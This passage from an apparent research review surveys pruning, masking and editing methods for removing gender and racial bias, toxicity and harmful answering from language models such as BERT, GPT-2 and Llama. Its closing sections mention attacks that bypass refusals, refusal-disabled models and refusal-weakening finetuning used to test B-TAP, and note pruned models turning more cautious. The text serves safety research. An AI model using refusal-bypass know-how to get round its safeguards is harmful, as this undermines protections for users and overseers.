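A score of 0 means no difference. If science words lean towards male terms by 0.05, arts words lean towards female terms by 0.03, and the standard deviation is 0.08, the score is 1. Joniak and Aizawa used three versions, SEAT-6, SEAT-7 and SEAT-8, which have different word lists. Kaneko and Bollegala note that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence.

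The stereotype score, from a dataset called StereoSet, is the percentage of cases in which a model rates a stereotyped option as more likely than the alternative. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options might be "soft" and "determined". A score of 50 is neutral, but a badly damaged model that chooses at random also scores 50. StereoSet has a separate language-modelling score to detect such damage, based on how often the model rates a sensible word as more likely than a meaningless one such as "fish". Joniak and Aizawa do not report it.

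### Less bias and worse performance

To measure the cost, they finetuned the pruned networks on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, and averaged the results. One of these tasks, CoLA, tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and a score of 0 means guessing. The table shows seven of their 16 masks:

| Pruned units | Layers and words in the loss | Stereotype score | SEAT-6, -7, -8 | CoLA | GLUE | Heads fully removed |
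|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.8 | 1.04, 0.22, 0.63 | 58.6 | 79.3 | – |
| 32 × 32 blocks | All, token | 51.9 | 0.91, 0.95, 0.92 | 0.0 | 62.2 | 0 |
| 32 × 32 blocks | All, sentence | 49.5 | 0.67, −0.40, −0.23 | 2.7 | 64.9 | 0 |
| 64 × 64 blocks | All, sentence | 49.3 | 0.28, 0.56, −0.06 | 5.9 | 66.0 | 1 |
| 128 × 128 blocks | Last, sentence | 49.5 | 0.10, 0.35, −0.22 | 0.0 | 63.9 | 2 |
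| Whole heads | All, token | 57.2 | 0.75, 0.49, 0.29 | 38.8 | 74.3 | 61 |
| Whole heads | All, sentence | 56.0 | 0.48, −0.17, 0.02 | 26.9 | 71.3 | 66 |
| Whole heads | Last, sentence | 58.7 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.34 | 36.7 | 71.3 | 93 |

In five of the 12 runs with square blocks, the stereotype score ended within a point of 50, but GLUE fell from 79.3 to between 62 and 66. Pruning whole heads disabled 40–65% of BERT's heads. It lowered GLUE less, to 71–74, but moved the stereotype score only a third to a half of the way to 50.

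Pruning reduced performance on grammar the most. With square blocks, the CoLA score never exceeded 15.5, while accuracy on MNLI stayed between 76% and 80%, compared with 85% for the unpruned network. For the 64 × 64 mask in the table, CoLA accounts for 5.9 of the 13.3 points lost on GLUE. Joniak and Aizawa suggest that BERT's grammatical abilities are weak to begin with and that removing weights breaks them.

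The two bias measures often disagree. The first mask in the table brings the stereotype score close to neutral but raises SEAT-7 from 0.22 to 0.95. The last has low SEAT scores but the highest stereotype score of all 16 masks. SEAT scores also vary a lot between runs. When Joniak and Aizawa finetuned BERT with the last-layer sentence loss and no pruning, SEAT-6 was 0.39, whereas Kaneko and Bollegala had reported 1.51 for the same method. Joniak and Aizawa say the random seed may explain such differences, and they ran each of their experiments with only one seed.

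Across the masks, models with less bias also performed worse. Joniak and Aizawa suggest that this may be a weakness of the debiasing loss. Damage from pruning could also explain it, since damage would lower GLUE scores and push the stereotype score towards 50 even if the mask had nothing to do with gender. Removing the same number of blocks at random would test this, but they did not run that control.

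### The price of freezing the weights

Joniak and Aizawa repeated the 32 × 32 runs while also training the weights. GLUE rose by 6 to 12 points, to between 71.5 and 74.4, with about half of the gain coming from CoLA. In the all-layer token run, for example, CoLA rose from 0 to 42.

Those 6 to 12 points may overstate the loss from freezing the weights. Joniak and Aizawa say that bias did not change significantly, but they report only SEAT scores for these runs, and SEAT-6 rose in three of the four. If the networks with trainable weights kept more bias, that may explain some of their advantage on GLUE.

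Finetuning with the same loss but no mask gave a better compromise between bias and performance. Applied to whole sentences in the second to fifth layers, it reached a stereotype score of 53.5 and a GLUE score of 74.7. The mask with the best GLUE score, 74.3, had a stereotype score of 57.2. So for BERT, most of the drop in performance seems to come from pruning with frozen weights, not from the debiasing loss.

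### Comparing two deliberately biased networks

Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, looked for bias by comparing two networks that differ in little besides that bias. They selected Wikipedia sentences with one gendered word and one stereotyped word, then swapped gendered words such as "aunt" and "uncle" to make two versions of the set. Every sentence fits the stereotype in one version and contradicts it in the other. They finetuned a separate BERT on each version.

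They then pruned both networks by magnitude in several rounds, to sparsities of up to 40%. The two resulting masks differed in less than 0.5% of the weights, and Lutz and colleagues took these as the ones that encode the bias. To edit a network, they moved only these weights towards or away from their values in the other network:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{reference}} - \theta_{\text{target}})$$

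If a weight is 0.03 in the target and pruned in the reference, $\alpha=0.5$ changes it to 0.015, $\alpha=1$ to 0 and $\alpha=2$ to −0.03.

Before editing, the stereotyped network scored 0.93 on WEAT, the word-level test on which SEAT is based, and the anti-stereotyped one scored −0.75. Nearly all the edits shifted bias in the intended direction, and $\alpha=2$ removed it completely according to WEAT. At 30% sparsity, editing these weights raised perplexity by at most 0.05, from about 5.7. After finetuning on MNLI, the edited networks scored at most 0.6 points below ordinary BERT. This is much less damage than Joniak and Aizawa's masks caused, although most of the edits give weights new values rather than only deleting them.

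As a control, Lutz and colleagues edited the same number of randomly chosen weights, and this had little or no effect on bias. The comparison is not entirely fair when the edit moves weights towards the reference. A random weight usually has almost the same value in both networks, so the edit barely changes it, while a weight that only one network has pruned changes by its full value. The control is fairer for the edit that deletes weights, because random weights are typically larger than those near the pruning cut-off.

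WEAT also tests many of the same associations that the finetuning strengthened or reversed. On the stereotype score, which covers a wider range of associations, the two networks differed by only about two points before editing (61.0 and 58.9). The experiment therefore mostly locates a bias that the researchers just added, not the one BERT learned in pretraining.

They came closer to the natural case by editing a BERT finetuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. Moving its weights away from the stereotyped network removed its bias on WEAT, but using the anti-stereotyped network as the reference gave mixed results. The method is also compute-intensive, taking 160 GPU hours to prune one network to 40% sparsity.

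### Different studies point to different layers

Joniak and Aizawa conclude that BERT encodes gender bias mostly in its intermediate layers. Their square-block masks usually removed less from the first and last layers than from the others, and whole-head pruning mainly affected the middle layers. Meissner and colleagues found that a shortcut mask removed the most from the early layers. Results for GPT-2 differ from both. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for the heads that make the model continue "The nurse said that" with "she". They contrast their result with that of Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, who mainly examined how the model links a pronoun to a person.

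| Study | Network | Behaviour | Most affected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joniak and Aizawa | Pretrained BERT | Gendered word associations | Intermediate layers |
| Meissner and colleagues | Finetuned BERT | A shortcut | Early layers, especially attention |
| Lutz and colleagues | BERT finetuned to be biased | Added gender associations | Last layers, especially attention output |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 | Pronoun after an occupation | Later half |
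| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 | Whom a pronoun refers to | Middle layers |

The first two disagree less than they seem to. When Joniak and Aizawa used their masks to choose layers for finetuning, they picked the second to fifth of 12, which could equally be called early. The clearest difference is in the first layer, which their masks left mostly unpruned.

The losses might explain this. Kaneko and Bollegala's loss penalises changes to the vectors in every layer, and removing weights from the first layer alters all the layers after it. Meissner and colleagues' loss depends only on the final answer, so an early change is not penalised if later layers can compensate for it. Their explanation, that the late layers are specific to the task, does not apply in the same way to a BERT that has not been finetuned. The behaviours also differ, since detecting word overlap requires comparing two sentences.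 No experiment separates these explanations, and each map comes from only one random seed or one mask.

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) also supports the view that bias concentrates in specific layers. Its review of earlier work includes Chintam's and Lutz's studies, although they used different networks and definitions of bias.

### Why a working mask may not be a map

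A mask that reduces bias shows the effect of removing certain weights, but it does not show that those weights stored the bias. The task masks of Zhao and colleagues differed between random seeds, as did the masks that suppressed facts in GPT-2, yet the task masks performed similarly. Masks that differ need not be arbitrary, because a behaviour may depend on a chain of weights, and breaking the chain anywhere would stop it.

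Deleting weights can also create behaviour, as Lu and colleagues' maths masks did, but that doesn't mean the deleted weights had stored an inability to do maths. A mask could likewise bring the stereotype score to 50 by creating a new preference that offsets the old one.

Research on editing facts gives another reason for caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They estimated where the model held each fact by damaging its input and restoring the internal signals of a few layers at a time, then used ROME to rewrite the fact at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the fact's estimated location explained only another 0.1%. An edit can therefore work well in a layer other than the one where the fact appears to be stored.

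The best evidence for Joniak and Aizawa's map of where bias sits comes from testing a prediction based on the masks. Finetuning only the second to fifth layers gave lower stereotype scores than finetuning with the loss on all layers, 58.5 against 61.5 for the token version and 53.5 against 56.9 for the sentence version. This evidence is weaker because they did not try any other group of four layers, and because SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 were further from zero with these four layers than with all layers.

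The 32 × 32 masks removed no complete heads, but this is weak evidence for Joniak and Aizawa's view that bias is spread over many heads. A mask with blocks of that size has to remove 48 of them to empty one head's part of a single matrix. With 128 × 128 blocks, removing six is enough to empty two heads' parts of a matrix, and those masks removed between two and eight complete heads.

### Controls and overlap between searches

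Better controls can strengthen the case that a behaviour is located in particular weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that pruning the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect, and that separate searches for different harms selected overlapping weights. They claim only that the selected weights are necessary for the behaviour, not sufficient.

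Chintam and colleagues compared three ways of finding the attention heads involved in gender bias in GPT-2. One swaps a head's output for its output on a sentence such as "The man said that" and measures the change in the predicted pronoun. Another removes connections between components one by one, and a third trains a mask over the heads. Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, whereas three random selections of ten from GPT-2's 144 heads would share 0.05 on average. But all three methods used the same sentences, and Chintam and colleagues think the choice of dataset explains why Vig and colleagues found heads in other layers.

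Lutz and colleagues report that masks from different random seeds had a similarity above 0.98, where 1 means identical. This is limited evidence of consistency, because at 30% sparsity, two masks with a similarity of 0.98 in the weights they keep can still differ in 1.4% of all weights, while the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped masks differ in less than 0.5%. It would be more useful to know how closely the small sets of selected weights agree across seeds.

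Even a correctly identified head may do other work as well. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, selected the 20 heads most sensitive to swapping "he" and "she" and compared two ways of changing them. One sets their whole output to zero. The other removes only the four directions, out of 64, in which the output varies most when the pronoun changes. The gap in the table is the average difference between the probabilities the model gives to the two pronouns, in percentage points:

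| Network | Change to the 20 heads | Pronoun gap | Perplexity | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 46.0 | 12.1 | 54.8 |
| BERT | Whole output removed | 20.7 | 13.4 | 56.2 |
| BERT | Four directions removed | 19.1 | 12.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-2 | None | 15.3 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| GPT-2 | Whole output removed | 10.5 | 96.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-2 | Four directions removed | 9.8 | 75.6 | 61.7 |

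Removing four directions reduced the gap slightly more and damaged GPT-2's language modelling much less. This suggests that the selected heads combine gender information with other functions, which a mask over whole heads cannot separate. But the gap is an imperfect measure of bias because it also shrinks when a model gives both pronouns a lower probability. The stereotype score, which here also covers race, religion and profession, moved slightly further from 50 in both networks.

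## Racial bias in language models and masks used outside the setting they came from

A mask that removes a bias in one setting may do little in another. Bias here means treating people differently because of race, gender or another social characteristic. The problem matters for large language models because the same model may suggest prices, screen job applicants and advise on savings. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) pruned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and tested how well the reduction in bias carried over to other settings.

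### Measuring racial bias through names

Ma and colleagues asked the model for advice about a person and changed only the person's name. In the main scenario, a user wants to buy something from, say, Hunter Becker or Jamal Washington and asks how much to offer first. People strongly associate each of the 64 names with either white or Black Americans. The model answered each prompt 100 times.

The measure of bias is the standardised mean difference:

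$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{Black}} - \bar{x}_{\text{white}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average offer for each group of names and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. If Black sellers get offers of $4,700 on average, white sellers get $5,290 and the standard deviation is $1,000, then $d$ is −0.59. The unpruned model's average $d$ was also −0.59 over ten products, from chairs to pianos. Ma and colleagues tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest gaps, so a typical purchase would show less bias.

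### How the heads and neurons were chosen

Their method needs no training. It scores every component on the prompts and removes those that matter much more for Black names than for white ones. An attention head's score is the largest attention weight that any later token places on the name. A neuron's score is its activation times its outgoing weights, summed over the tokens. This score is modelled on the Wanda measure, which Deletion Tuning uses for its starting scores.

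Ma and colleagues average each score over the Black names and over the white names, which gives two rankings. The mask removes

$$D = \text{top}_{40\%}(\text{Black names}) \setminus \text{top}_{35\%}(\text{white names})$$

so a neuron goes if it is in the first group but not in the second. For heads, the cut-offs are the top 40 and the top 5. The subtraction is meant to protect general ability by sparing components that also matter a great deal for white names. A search over many pairs of cut-offs produced these values, which balance low bias against sensible answers.

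The unequal cut-offs weaken the mask's link to race. Even if the two rankings were identical, the rule would remove the neurons ranked between 35% and 40%. A mask for a single prompt therefore removes at least 5% of the neurons, and some of them may respond equally to both groups of names. With heads, the rule keeps at most five of the 40 that attend most to Black names, even if all 40 attend just as much to white names.

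### Results in the same setting and in others

Ma and colleagues tested three kinds of mask on the ten purchase prompts. The simplest is made from the same prompt it is tested on. The second contains only components selected for all nine of the other purchase prompts. The third contains only components selected for all nine prompts in a different set, with three each about services (such as the hourly cost of tax preparation), activities (such as weekly hours of skiing) and finance (such as the share of income to save for school fees).

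| Prompts used to find the mask | Neurons: remaining bias | Neurons: bias removed | Heads: remaining bias | Heads: bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | −0.59 | – | −0.59 | – |
| Same product | +0.07 | 88% | −0.17 | 71% |
| Nine other products | −0.20 | 66% | −0.31 | 47% |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 | 37% | −0.57 | 3% |

Removing neurons worked better than removing heads in every case. With a mask found on the same prompt, only a slight bias remained, in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues call this the best case and warn of overfitting, since the same prompts and names were used to find the mask and to test it.

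The paper describes the last row as a mask from financial decision-making that removes only about 40% of the bias in commercial transactions. But only three of the nine prompts used to make that mask concern finance, so the experiment tests transfer from a mixture of other topics to commercial transactions. Nobody tested transfer in the opposite direction.

Pruning hardly affected whether the answers were usable. With every mask, at least 98% were numbers within the range of the unpruned model's answers. This test is lenient, because a pruned model could suggest the same poor offer to everyone and still pass. It is also the study's only measure of performance. Removing 5% or more of the neurons could harm the model's knowledge or reasoning without changing this figure, so the effect on general ability is unknown.

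### Separate biases or overfitted scores

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in a form specific to each context. They report that the neurons selected for other scenarios overlap with those for purchases by only 12–16%, less than the purchase masks overlap with each other. How far this overlap exceeds chance depends on mask size, since random masks that each removed 5% of the neurons would overlap by 5%.

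Mask size could also explain much of the table, since a smaller mask may remove less bias simply because it removes less of the network. Nine prompts on different topics have fewer neurons in common than nine that differ only in the product, and Ma and colleagues confirm that the cross-topic mask changes the fewest components. Comparing masks of equal size, including random ones, would settle whether size is the explanation.

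Overfitting to the prompts is another explanation. The scores depend on how components respond to particular sentences, not on whether the suggested price goes up or down. Replacing "chair" with "grill" reduced the share of bias removed from 88% to 66%. The model seems unlikely to have a separate racial bias for each product, so part of this drop must come from the smaller mask or from scores that fit the wording too closely. Both problems would be worse when the whole sentence changes.

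Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, varied the topic and the wording separately. They asked two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, to decide on university admissions and job applications, with race implied by the applicant's name. They searched for a race subspace, a set of directions in the model's activations along which a change affects the decision in the same way as changing the name. Replacing each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%.

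The subspace from admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring, but the correction could fail when the admissions prompts used a new template or when a prompt stated the applicant's race directly. For Gemma, changing the wording could therefore do more harm than changing the topic, as one would expect if the correction had overfitted its prompts. The results transferred even less well for Llama.

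Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got much better transfer with a simpler method. They used a set of artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and computed the average difference between a model's internal numbers for Black and white people. This gives a direction $u$ for each layer. At run time, they shift the internal numbers $v$ along that direction to a neutral midpoint $b$:

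$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The correction was tested on real résumés, with details about an actual employer added to the prompt. Without it, four open models with 12 to 27 billion weights showed gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The correction reduced the gaps to typically below 1 point and always below 2.5, and it also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at the candidate's race. The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

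A general representation of race can therefore exist even if neuron masks transfer poorly. Suppose two neurons have the values 2 and 1, and race lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The amount of race information is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. Deleting the first neuron reduces this to 0.8, and deleting the second reduces it to 1.2. Deleting both removes all of it, but also destroys everything else they encode. Shifting the two values along the race direction can change the race information without changing what else the neurons encode. The comparison with Ma and colleagues is not exact, because the artificial scenarios included hiring and were far more varied than nine prompts.

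Choosing neurons by their effect on the biased answer may help a mask transfer. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as one that calls women too sensitive and one that says the same about men. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in steps and added up its effect on the gap between the probabilities of the two groups. They then silenced the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two people. They scored only questions whose text does not give the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown".

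| Model | Bias on BBQ | Accuracy on knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

The correction carried over from filling in a blank to answering questions, in four languages. But the largest fall in bias came with the most damage, and a model that answers at random would score zero on this measure of bias. Olmo is better evidence of transfer, because its bias fell by a quarter with a loss of 1.5 points. By comparison, Gamboa and colleagues silenced neurons that are active mainly on biased text, which reduced bias by only 1–20%.

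### Who should be liable

Ma and colleagues argue from their results that the law should hold deployers, the businesses that put a model to a particular use, liable for racial bias as part of a wider approach. If a few general neurons caused the bias everywhere, a model's developer could remove them once for all its users, but if the bias depends on the context, the deployer is better placed to find and correct it. The researchers see support in the European Union's AI Act, which places additional duties on deployers in high-risk areas. They also discuss *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case in which the court agreed that a provider of résumé screening could be liable for discrimination, as employers are. They think extending liability further, to the developer of the underlying model, may be less effective unless that developer can get data from the specific use.

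One pruning method's failure to transfer is weak support for this. Karvonen and Marks derived their correction from generic scenarios that any developer could use. Many deployers also access a model only through its developer's servers, so they cannot prune it or edit its internal values.

Other evidence from the same study supports testing by deployers. In simple prompts, instructions not to discriminate kept the gap small. When Karvonen and Marks added a description of the employer, the gap for one Mistral model rose from 2 to 11 points despite the same instructions, and leading commercial models developed gaps of 6–9 points. A developer can't check every description a customer might add, so deployers are well placed to discover a bias, even where the developer is better able to repair it.

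### Searching over combinations of heads

Ma and colleagues score each component separately, but removing two heads together can have a different effect than their separate effects suggest. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) searched over combinations of heads to reduce gender bias. Testing every combination is infeasible because Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, which gives $2^{1024}$ possible masks, and measuring the effect of one mask takes about 13 minutes.

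To solve this, they trained two small neural networks that take a list of the missing heads as input. One predicts the bias and the other the perplexity. The training data came from measuring tens of thousands of random masks on each language model (27,493 for Llama 2). A prediction takes about a third of a millisecond, so the search can try nearly 3,000 masks per second.

The search itself is simulated annealing, which imitates the slow cooling of metal. It starts with a random mask and repeatedly removes or restores one head. Each mask has the cost

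$$\text{cost} = \epsilon \cdot \text{bias} + (1-\epsilon)\cdot \text{perplexity}$$

where both values are the networks' predictions, scaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1. The search always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by $\Delta$, the search accepts it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls over time. For an increase of 0.02, this probability is 67% at a temperature of 0.05 and 14% at 0.01. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search to escape from masks that no single change can improve. After three hours, Dasu and colleagues apply the best mask to the real language model and measure its effect.

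The measure of bias comes from HolisticBias, a large set of prompts that mention different social groups. A classifier rates how toxic the model's continuations are, from 0 to 1. If $T_g$ is the average toxicity for subgroup $g$, and $\bar{T}$ is the average over subgroups, then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_g |\bar{T} - T_g|$$

With toxicities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three subgroups, the bias is 0.2.

The table gives bias, then perplexity. FASP is an earlier method that measures the effect of removing each head separately. The random column shows the lowest bias from several random masks.

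| Model | Unpruned | Annealing search | FASP | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.43, 65.3 | 0.29, 74.9 | 0.31, 78.2 | 0.33, 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.40, 43.6 | 0.26, 52.1 | 0.27, 58.1 | 0.29, 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.40, 35.6 | 0.24, 41.9 | 0.22, 47.2 | 0.17, 54 million |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.44, 17.4 | 0.29, 18.5 | 0.34, 19.4 | 0.41, 17.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.45, 11.7 | 0.26, 13.2 | 0.29, 13.2 | 0.38, 14.6 |
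| Llama 2 7B | 0.40, 6.8 | 0.32, 7.2 | 0.34, 6.8 | 0.38, 9.5 |

The annealing search reduced bias by 21–41% and beat FASP on both measures in four of the six models, but it also raised perplexity by 6–19%.

A low bias score can be misleading. A random mask gave GPT-Neo 125M the lowest bias in the table, but its perplexity of 54 million means the model was producing nonsense. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that meaningless text scores low on bias, which is why the search also needs to predict perplexity. Even without such a collapse, random pruning achieved about 70% of the search's reduction in bias on the two GPT-2 models. It achieved only 19–37% on the three largest models, so the choice of heads clearly mattered for those.

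The predictions are also imprecise. The bias network's typical error was 0.06 to 0.09, close to the improvement of 0.08 on Llama 2. When Dasu and colleagues had the search minimise only predicted bias on that model, the real bias was 0.37, compared with 0.32 when the search considered both measures.

Measuring about 27,000 masks and training the predictors took about 1,900 GPU hours. After that, trying a different balance between bias and perplexity requires only another three-hour search on an ordinary computer.

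### Effects on other biases

A mask against one bias may make another worse. Dasu and colleagues checked this by testing the masks they had found for gender on four other kinds of bias. All four fell in all six models:

| Bias | Reduction across the six models | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 16–31% | 0.46 → 0.39 |
| Nationality | 11–29% | 0.25 → 0.22 |
| Sexual orientation | 19–38% | 0.61 → 0.49 |
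| Age | 33–65% | 0.06 → 0.03 |

This may be because pruning makes everything the model writes less toxic, or because the same heads cause several biases. The first explanation is simpler. If pruning halves all toxicity, the differences between groups halve as well. In the example above, the toxicities would become 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and the measured bias would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, even though each group's toxicity relative to the others would not change. Comparing average toxicity before and after pruning would show whether toxicity fell overall. HolisticBias also includes eight categories that Dasu and colleagues did not test.

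Gamboa and colleagues provide more direct evidence of shared components. They selected 500 neurons for each of seven kinds of bias and found that any two kinds shared between 11% and 81% of their neurons. Random selections of 500 neurons from a model of this size would share almost none. Some of the overlap may come from the instruction to fill in a blank, which every prompt included. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) also reports benefits across categories, but from strengthening neurons associated with knowledge about bias. Strengthening neurons found with questions about race also reduced gender bias.

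Pruning neurons that affect several biases may not reduce all of them, because a neuron may increase one bias and restrain another. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) compared activations on prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and removed the neurons with the largest differences, whether they strengthened or weakened the stereotype. In the output of a small Llama model, removing five neurons selected for race changed a police officer's threat to shoot a Black man into a demand to search him. The same mask made the model write that neighbours started to hate a Latino family, which the unpruned model had not written.

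Changing the size of the mask could also reverse its effect. In that model, removing five neurons selected for religion lowered the religious bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions from 5.3% to 3.7%, while removing 40 raised it to 6.7%. These changes are small, since five of 600 answers switching from the stereotyped person to the other one would lower the score by 1.7 points. The model retained an average of 99.5% of its original scores on general ability. A mask can therefore have unpredictable effects on bias even when it barely affects a model's other abilities.

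Methods other than pruning also have side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to give unbiased answers to BBQ questions about gender. Overall accuracy rose for every other characteristic they tested. But on ambiguous questions, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance, and Llama also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability. Overall accuracy still rose for these characteristics because it improved strongly on questions where the text gives the answer. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) also found both helpful and harmful side effects when it targeted one bias at a time, including a run in which a language-modelling score fell by more than 20%.

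## Harmful, false and misaligned answers in large language models

A racial gap in suggested prices only shows up across many answers, but a single answer can be toxic, dangerous or false. Researchers can therefore collect examples of such answers and look for the parts of a network that make them more likely. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, trained a mask over the connections between a network's components to minimise

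$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{unwanted}} + \lambda R$$

The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary data, and the second makes it worse at the unwanted behaviour. The penalty $R$ discourages removing many connections, whereas the penalty in movement pruning favours removal. With $R$, a connection should go only if removing it improves the first two terms by more than it increases the penalty.

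They tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using 30 images of the digit 3 to represent the unwanted behaviour. Each connection in this network is a single weight. They merged the ten digits into five pairs with one output each, so that the mask could not simply cut off an output used only for the digit 3. The mask removed 400 of about 38,000 weights. Accuracy on new images of 3 fell from nearly 100% to 21%, about the same as guessing, while accuracy on other digits fell from 99% to 97%.

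For GPT-2, the components were the 144 attention heads, the 12 feed-forward layers, the input and the output, with 11,611 connections between them. If the mask removes the connection from one head to another, the second head no longer receives the first one's output, though other components still do. The program that runs the model has to apply the mask. Deleting individual weights cannot remove a single connection, because each head receives the sum of all earlier outputs and has no separate weights for each output.

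The unwanted examples were highly toxic posts from the online forum 4chan. A classifier scored the model's continuations of such posts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The worst prompts are those where the original model scored above 0.9:

| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
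| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections set to their average | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Finetuned with the same two loss terms | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

Removing 12 connections lowered average toxicity by 28% and barely changed the loss on ordinary text. The larger fall on the worst prompts may be misleading. Li and colleagues selected these prompts because the original model's continuations scored high for toxicity. If the continuations involved chance, the same model would probably also have scored lower on a second attempt.

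Finetuning removed nearly all the toxicity, but the finetuned model predicted ordinary text very badly after a toxic passage. Its low toxicity score may therefore be partly due to incoherent text. The masks avoided this damage but left most of the toxicity. Li and colleagues did not test 12 random connections, so it is unclear how much the choice of connections mattered.

### Scoring every weight in one pass

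B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning) avoids the cost of training a score for each weight. It computes all the scores from the unpruned model in one forward and backward pass over a set of examples. Orgad and colleagues used it to find weights that language models need in order to answer harmful requests. If $L$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, each weight's score is

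$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I_{ij}$, where $I_{ij}$ is the weight's score. Frozen-weight movement pruning sums the same estimate over thousands of steps. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. B-TAP averages the scores over many answers and removes the weights with the most negative averages. Removing weights with large positive scores would make the harmful answers more likely.

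B-TAP calculates this estimate only once and removes all the selected weights together, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination. Suppose two weights supply the same signal and either is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing one changes almost nothing, so both score near zero, although removing both would stop the behaviour.

To protect other abilities, B-TAP also scores each weight on answers to ordinary instructions. It ignores the sign here, since a large change in either direction could do damage. The mask then removes

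$$D = \text{top}_{q}(\text{harmful answers}) \setminus \text{top}_{p}(\text{ordinary answers})$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%. Ma and colleagues' masks against racial bias also subtract one ranking from another. B-TAP's cut-offs, unlike theirs, would remove nothing if the two rankings were identical, because the protected group is larger than the group of candidates.

Each ranking used 412 examples. The harmful answers came from a version of the same model with its refusals disabled. The final masks removed about 0.0005–0.001% of all weights, or at most about 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model.

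### How much harmful answering remains

Orgad and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion. A classifier scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and relevant its information was. These models already refuse many harmful requests, so the tests used attacks that bypass refusals, and the hardest test also disabled the refusals themselves.

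The best masks cut scores in the hardest test by 82–95% on requests from the collection that supplied the pruning examples, and lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most five points. They were less effective on a separate collection, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46 on that collection. With their refusals disabled but no pruning for harm, they scored 0.67 and 0.66, even without a further attack. The largest model therefore kept much of its ability to give harmful answers. Part of the difference between the two collections may come from tuning, because Orgad and colleagues chose the cut-offs using requests from the first.

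Pruning reduced the scores by 32% to more than 99% across five other kinds of attack. The reduction was smallest when the attack was finetuning the largest model on harmless instructions, which weakens refusals without teaching harmful answers.

Removing random weights of similar size changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Removing the second group of weights in the B-TAP ranking reduced harmful answers, but less than removing the first group did, especially under the strongest attacks. For Llama, the difference was modest, and removing the second group also damaged instruction following more.

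B-TAP was also used to remove factual knowledge, with weights selected by their effect on answers to trivia questions. As the models' trivia accuracy fell, so did their ability to give harmful answers. The weights used for factual recall apparently serve other purposes too, so B-TAP cannot remove every ability without affecting others.

### Refusals and other side effects

Average performance on general tests stayed fairly close to the original, but the pruned models became much more cautious:

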